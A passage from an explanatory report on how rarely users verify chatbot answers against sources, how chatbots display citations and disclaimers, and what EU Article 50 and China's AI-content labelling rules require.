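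The 1% figure is approximate because the researchers retrieved the summaries in April, after the searches had taken place, and counted clicks on no more than three sources per summary. Even so, it is far below the 8% or so of links that people in the earlier example had to open to offset the reassurance of seeing a link. If they opened 1%, they would accept about 94% of wrong answers, compared with 90% without links. That example assumed that unopened links reassure people, and the browsing records can't show whether they did.

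### Why the figures differ

95% of people can sometimes verify answers even if only 1% of visits end in a click on a source. Suppose 1,000 people each ask 100 questions, and 947 of them check five answers each. All 947 can truthfully say they sometimes verify answers, but together they check less than 5% of the 100,000 answers.

The studies also record different actions. A transcript shows a user asking the chatbot "What is your source?" but doesn't show the user opening a new tab, and opening a tab is closer to what most people in the survey said they did. If the tenant reads the housing statute and finds that sixty days is correct, the next message may only ask for help with a letter, which Biswas and Lin would count as accepting. They would count "Are you sure?" as checking, although a model that makes the same mistake every time may just repeat it.

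People probably also exaggerate when they report their own behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had used linked sources about twice as often as they had opened any. Neither Warren and colleagues nor Ryser and colleagues compared people's answers with logs of what they did, so we can't tell how much exaggeration contributed to their results.

Checking only some answers can be a good strategy if people choose the right ones. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to check. Checking these answers helps prevent serious mistakes, but it finds more errors only if important answers are wrong more often than others. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to check its answers against other sources. Knowing more about chatbots did not make people check more,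 but it improved their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. A survey that asked only how often people check would miss that benefit.

Even professionals don't always check AI outputs when the stakes are high. Lawyers have the training and incentive to look up a precedent, yet Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that had catalogued 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Because the database collects failures, it can't be used to determine how often lawyers caught a false citation before filing.

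### What users now see

The easiest cue for organisations to add is a standing disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A company's marketing can undermine its own disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its output as checked. A disclaimer may also offer the company little legal protection. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

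Chatbots often link to sources when they search the web. *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted these links in answers to English questions about mental health. ChatGPT showed an average of 27 sources per answer, Google's AI Overviews 13 and Perplexity 9. Few people would read 27 sources, and the count doesn't show which one supports the claim they care about. Asking for a list of sources raised ChatGPT's average to 37 and barely changed the other two.

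Links are less common in other settings. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found at least one source in 47% of a chatbot's answers on a social bias test and 61% on a safety test. The answers had no sources when web search was off. When researchers asked six models to cite sources for answers about the news, the models did so 85% to 98% of the time, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). The study treats citation rate as separate from accuracy.

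Chatbots can also make an answer sound well sourced without giving a link. In Biswas and Lin's records, 31.9% of the answers that users engaged with mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because about a third of the mentions in a small sample were false positives, and saved transcripts can lose links that users saw on the screen. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's saved answers contained a web address, which seems inconsistent with the nine sources per answer in *Sources of Truth*.

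Labels for AI-made text vary in who adds them and what they describe. *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, an article by the user-research firm Nielsen Norman Group, gives two examples. Google Docs marked part of a document with "This section resembles AI text", which is a guess about its origin. The American news station KXAN stated on a story that its journalists had gathered the facts, AI had helped reformat it, and staff had edited and approved it. The KXAN note gives readers far more information, provided it is true. The article also mentions a watermark, invisible to readers but detectable by software, that Anthropic released for its newer Claude models.

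Unlike the tenant's orange mark, none of these cues points to a particular claim that may be false. They also do not show whether a chatbot treats different groups of people equally.

### What the law requires

The European Union's rules on labelling began to apply on 2 August 2026, under Article 50 of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out four main duties for AI-made content and chatbots:

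- Companies that provide chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide generative AI must add marks to its output that software can detect.
- Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must label them visibly. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic.
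- They must also label AI-made text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person or editor has reviewed its substance and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it.

Companies whose systems were on sale before August had until 2 December to add the detectable marks. The other duties had no such delay. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), which offers companies one way to show that they comply.

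The exception for reviewed text could make the label more useful. If newsrooms leave the label off AI-assisted stories that an editor has reviewed (a spell-check does not count), most labelled text will be unreviewed and so more likely to contain errors. But careful newsrooms may keep labelling reviewed stories, as KXAN did, and readers could not then tell from the words "AI-generated" whether an editor had reviewed a story.

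The rules also leave large gaps. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons and posts it on social media does not have to label it. Readers who expect the law to cover every fake may trust an unlabelled one more. Only published text must be labelled, so the tenant's chatbot must be clearly identified as AI, but its answer about notice periods needs no visible label.

China's rules extend to ordinary users. The *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued, took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put visible labels on AI-made content that could confuse the public, and record its origin in the file's metadata. People who post AI-made content must declare it. Platforms must then choose between three notices, depending on the evidence:

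| Evidence | Notice to viewers |
|---|---|
| The metadata identifies the content as AI-made | It is AI-generated |
| The metadata does not, but the person posting declares it | It may be AI-generated |
| Neither does, but the platform detects signs of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

These notices show viewers how strong the evidence is that AI generated the content, which a single label would not. They do not show whether the content is true, but a viewer could easily take "suspected" to mean that the platform doubts what the content claims.

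A legal duty to label content also doesn't show how often viewers see a label. The test of five platforms described earlier can't establish a rate because it used only one image, and it concerned content credentials, not compliance with either law. To measure that rate, researchers would need to post many items of known origin and count the labels viewers see, including any mistakenly put on human-made items.

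### Which answers were right?

None of the surveys, transcripts or browsing records described here shows which answers were right. If Biswas and Lin's scrutiny rate applied to 1,000 answers, of which 800 were right and 200 wrong, users would question 287 of the 1,000. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Right answers questioned (of 800) | Wrong answers questioned (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
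| Users question answers at random | 230 | 57 |
| Users question every wrong answer | 87 | 200 |

In the first case, scrutiny does not help separate right answers from wrong ones, while in the second, users notice every error. The transcripts are equally consistent with both cases, and a cue that led users to scrutinize answers more often could move them towards either.

Researchers could narrow this down by having experts grade a sample of real answers and comparing how users responded to the right and wrong ones. They would still need to know what users did outside the chat. Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies of the AI advisers that organisations offer. They recommend recording doubt, checking and reliance separately, and distinguishing attempts to check from successful checks. For example, the tenant might doubt the sixty days, search for the statute, open another state's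 law by mistake and send the letter anyway. The browsing record and transcript would show a click on a legal source and an accepted answer.
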